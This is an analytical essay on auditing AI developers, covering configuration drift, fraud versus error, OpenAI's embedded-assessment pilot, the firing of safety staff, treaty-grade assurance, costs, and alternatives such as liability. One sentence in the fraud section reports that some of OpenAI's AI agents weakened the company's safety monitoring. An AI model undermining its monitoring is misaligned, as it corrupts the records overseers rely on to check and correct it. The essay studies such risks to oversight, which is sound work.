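Suppose Developer B's auditor finds in March that its chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. In April the product team lets the chatbot search the web. In May the team starts sending easy-looking questions to a cheaper model. In June someone relaxes a filter that customers had complained about. The main model's weights haven't changed since March, but the finding may no longer be true. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift* and warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

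Some findings stay valid much longer than others. Suppose, for illustration, that each week brings a 10% chance of a change that undermines the finding about the chatbot's refusals, and a 1% chance of one that undermines a finding about who can veto a release. After six months, the chance that the finding still holds is about 6% for refusals and 77% for vetoes. With rates like these, a yearly report could be reasonable for governance but nearly useless for a product's behaviour.

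As remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose expiry conditions, reviews after major changes, and continuous monitoring. An expiry condition could be a material change to the model version, the safety settings or the way users reach the model. Similarly, in aviation, a company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. There is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should cancel an earlier finding. If every edit to the chatbot's standing instructions counted, the certificate would be under review most of the time and readers would learn to ignore its status. If only a new model counted, Developer B could make all three of its changes and keep the certificate. Somebody also has to notice the change, and if that is the developer, readers are again relying on its word.

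Sending the auditor back after each major change would produce fresh evidence, but slowly. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe typically takes a few weeks. If Developer B made one major change a month and each review took three weeks, the auditor would be there most of the year, and each finding would be current for little more than a week. This works much better if the developer waits for the review before making the change, but developers that compete on speed will resist waiting.

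Only monitoring by software can keep up with daily changes. A program could ask the chatbot the same few thousand questions every night and raise an alarm when the answers shifted. With more access, an auditor could also compare a statistical signature of the model it examined with that of the model customers are using, to check whether the developer had swapped models. But such programs can't judge whether a change is dangerous, and monitoring the public product gives no information about models that only employees use. Monitoring seems most useful for deciding when people should inspect again.

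If developers accepted all three remedies, customers could rely reasonably well on a recent finding about a released product. They would be much less protected against changes to an unreleased model, because the auditor would depend on the developer to report the change or allow monitoring inside the company.

### Error and fraud

Auditors distinguish *fraud* from *error* by whether the misstatement was deliberate. PCAOB's *AS 2401* requires auditors of American listed companies to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement of either kind. But an archived PCAOB standard states that even a properly planned and performed audit may miss a material misstatement caused by fraud. People can collude, falsify or withhold documents, and managers can override controls that seem to work. *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*, a guide to a revised standard from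 the accounting firm Crowe, says that an ordinary audit is still not a forensic investigation. These sources concern company accounts, but their reasoning applies at least as strongly to safety practices, because an auditor who can ask a bank to confirm a balance has nobody comparable to ask about a safety test.

Deception is much harder to catch than carelessness, as Developer B's 2,000 grants of access to model weights illustrate. If careless staff let 100 people in without approval, a random sample of 60 grants would probably include at least one of theirs, and the auditor would notice the missing ticket. If a research head secretly let those 100 people in and forged the tickets, the sample would be just as likely to include one, but the auditor would find a ticket and see nothing wrong with it. Checking all 2,000 grants would not help. The auditor needs a source that the forger does not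 control, such as another team's records or an employee who is willing to talk.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-2 auditor, who would spend months inside a developer, assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Such an audit can still expose negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice. This is useful if carelessness causes more problems at AI developers than fraud does, which may well be the case. But the audit is a poor basis for trusting a company that has both a strong motive to cheat and the means to do so.

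AI developers also face a problem that the distinction between error and fraud does not cover. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An auditor who relied on records from such monitoring could reach a false conclusion even if no person had made a mistake or lied about the records.

### What outside assessors may see at OpenAI

An auditor can also miss something important because the company has limited the auditor's access. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is much narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

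Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of the four. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected alignment tests and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and may request the removal of confidential material from the report. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

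The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI has not released, which are the models outsiders know least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the full findings, so somebody with authority will read them.

Access to people is limited too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to report something about a manager in confidence would therefore gain little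 from talking to them.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He thinks it plausible that the programme meets the company's promise under the White House accord, as OpenAI claims. If so, that is mainly because the accord requires so little.

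A company that has to protect its secrets can reasonably start with six weeks and a short list of models. Transluce will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion whenever a company refuses access without adequate justification. Financial auditors have an established version of this rule, and applying it to AI companies would discourage them from refusing.

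Deeper access can make auditors less critical. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also worries that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Companies and auditors can reduce that risk by rotating team members, though the team then loses what the departing members have learned.

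### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the only source that a deceptive company does not fully control, so an auditor depends on their willingness to speak. A dispute in October 2026 over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, has made that willingness less certain. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

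Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three fired employees say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside auditors' access.

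OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not disclosed the specific reasons.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and the three cases may well differ. One fear in the letter has not come true so far, since METR is among the four organisations OpenAI invited in November. The narrow rules on whom assessors may speak to are more consistent with the researchers' worries, although a company that had just suffered a real breach of confidence might write similar rules.

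Under either account, the episode would probably make an engineer with doubts about a safety test less frank with an auditor. If Korbak is right, an employee lost his job over conversations that an outside investigation required. If OpenAI is right, the company enforced rules that it needs in order to let outsiders in at all, but explained itself so little that other employees can't tell what those rules forbid. A company could reduce this effect by writing down what staff may tell an auditor and making a legally enforceable promise not to punish them for it.

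An ordinary security audit could settle one detail of Wang's case. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, and that the department never completed the request. An auditor who tested requests to remove access could look for hers and see what happened to it. If she is right, this was the same kind of failure as the forgotten account at Developer B.

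### What "treaty-grade" assurance would add

Brundage and colleagues call their highest level, AAL-4, "treaty-grade" because countries that distrust each other need this sort of confidence before signing an arms control agreement. They have in mind agreements such as one between the United States and China on basic AI safety and security. The finding would have to hold even if the developer used large resources to cheat.

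Several independently chosen teams would examine the same company without relying on each other's tools. They would inspect buildings at short notice and keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. They would also check the computing hardware, taking some samples apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn a bounty for revealing undeclared computers. The research head with the forged tickets would then have to deceive the teams checking the access log and hardware records, as well as everyone who might want the bounty.

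Some gaps would remain, such as an entirely new way to evade the checks. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that methods for AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they stressed that this was very uncertain. More importantly, treaty-grade assurance would strengthen only the premise that nobody deceives the auditor. Even if two governments were nearly certain that a developer had kept to an agreed limit on training, the limit could still be too loose to prevent a disaster.

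### What readers conclude from a badge

Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion. It describes a three-week evaluation through the same kind of access that customers have, and ends, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." A careful reader would notice how limited this is, but on a website it would probably become a badge with the word "audited". Many visitors would take the badge to mean the company is safe, much as visitors to sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal probably assumed TRUSTe had checked more than it had.

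Homewood and colleagues warn that wrongly clearing a company can create a false sense of security both inside and outside it. A safety team that has just passed a review may argue less hard for another month of testing. Legislators may postpone a law because every large developer already holds a certificate. In such cases a certificate could leave people worse off than no certificate, because without one they would have stayed suspicious.

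Better wording would help a little. A badge could state the product examined, the length of the examination and its date, for example "chatbot only, three weeks, March 2026", and a developer that had paid for a deeper examination would be glad to display those details. But someone who only glances at a badge won't read them. The premise is fairly safe for large customers, insurers and regulators, who are the most able to read a report properly because they employ specialists, but it is weak for the general public.

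Readers can also make the opposite mistake of reading too much into exceptions. If customers punish developers for every published exception, developers will look for auditors who find fewer.

### Who can afford an audit

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. For a company large enough to fall under the Illinois Act, $1 million is negligible, but for a startup with revenue of $5 million it is 20% of revenue. Homewood and colleagues add that some costs, such as managers' time, do not fall when the review is smaller. If large customers demanded the same audit from every AI supplier, they could drive out small developers and protect the biggest ones from competition.

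One way to spare small companies the cost of an audit is to exempt them, as Illinois does. This works as long as they do not build the most dangerous models. If one did, it would escape the scrutiny as well as the cost. Larger developers could instead pay into a fund that covers audits of small companies with very capable models, which would also stop those companies from choosing a lenient auditor. Homewood and colleagues suggest ways for other companies to save time, such as naming one employee to deal with the reviewer.

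Reviews can also make a company less secure. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That count covers all third parties, not just reviewers, and is small for two decades. Homewood and colleagues also think reviewers may find enough flaws to leave a company more secure overall. For developers that can easily afford reviews, false reassurance is probably a bigger problem than either the expense or the security risk.

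### Certification compared with the alternatives

Governments and customers have other ways to learn about a developer or influence what it does. Each can do something that the others do badly or not at all.

| Method | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Whether routine practices worked over a whole period, judged by the same criteria at many companies | Concealment, and dangers that the criteria leave out |
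| Government inspection | What is in records that the company would rather not hand over | Too few skilled inspectors, or no political will |
| Model testing | How a particular model behaves in particular situations | Untested situations, and what the company does with the results |
| Whistleblower protection | What people inside knew and somebody tried to hide | Cases where nobody inside knows, or nobody dares to speak |
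| Liability | Whether the company's conduct caused a harm, and who must pay | Harm too large to compensate, or impossible to trace |

The advantage of government inspectors is that they can compel a company to cooperate. Congressman Casar asked OpenAI for its logs of the July incidents and later complained that the company had not released them. His letter was only a request, whereas a company that ignored an inspector with legal powers could face a penalty. After the Hugging Face break-in, leaders in AI argued in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) that the incident had revealed how limited the US government's view of advanced models was. They urged the administration to investigate with the support of independent auditors. That combination makes sense, because the government has the authority but fewer of the skills than the auditors. Inspectors also need not be paid by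 the company they inspect, although the company can still lobby the politicians who set their budget.

Testing a model produces the most direct evidence about the outcome people care about. If testers get a model to write a working attack on a power station, it doesn't matter how well the company kept its approval records. But testers who find nothing have learned only about the situations they tried, on the version they had. They also can't learn from the model whether the company would have delayed the release if the results had been bad, which an auditor can learn by reading the minutes of past release decisions.

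Whistleblowers can expose fraud that ordinary audits miss. Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) summarises a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases in which people had defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed the fraud in 43% of cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. CFO Brew's *employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method.

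The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, and an employee stealing from a company differs from a company deceiving the public. Fewer people may know about a company's deception, and they might have to report their own bosses. Even so, the figures are a good reason to protect people who talk to auditors, which the Illinois Act does not clearly do. Protecting whistleblowers costs very little compared with an audit, but it can't provide positive evidence, because employees' silence may mean either that nothing is wrong or that everyone is afraid.

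Liability differs from the rest because it works mainly through the expectation of having to pay. A developer that could lose a large lawsuit has a reason to deal with dangers that auditors have no criteria for and inspectors haven't heard of. A court can also order the company to produce internal documents, though usually only after somebody has suffered harm. The threat weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so the last $450 billion costs its owners nothing.

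Insurance could make up part of that difference. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI should require leading developers to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer could then charge more or refuse cover after a bad audit, and it would lose money if it relied on an auditor who had missed something.
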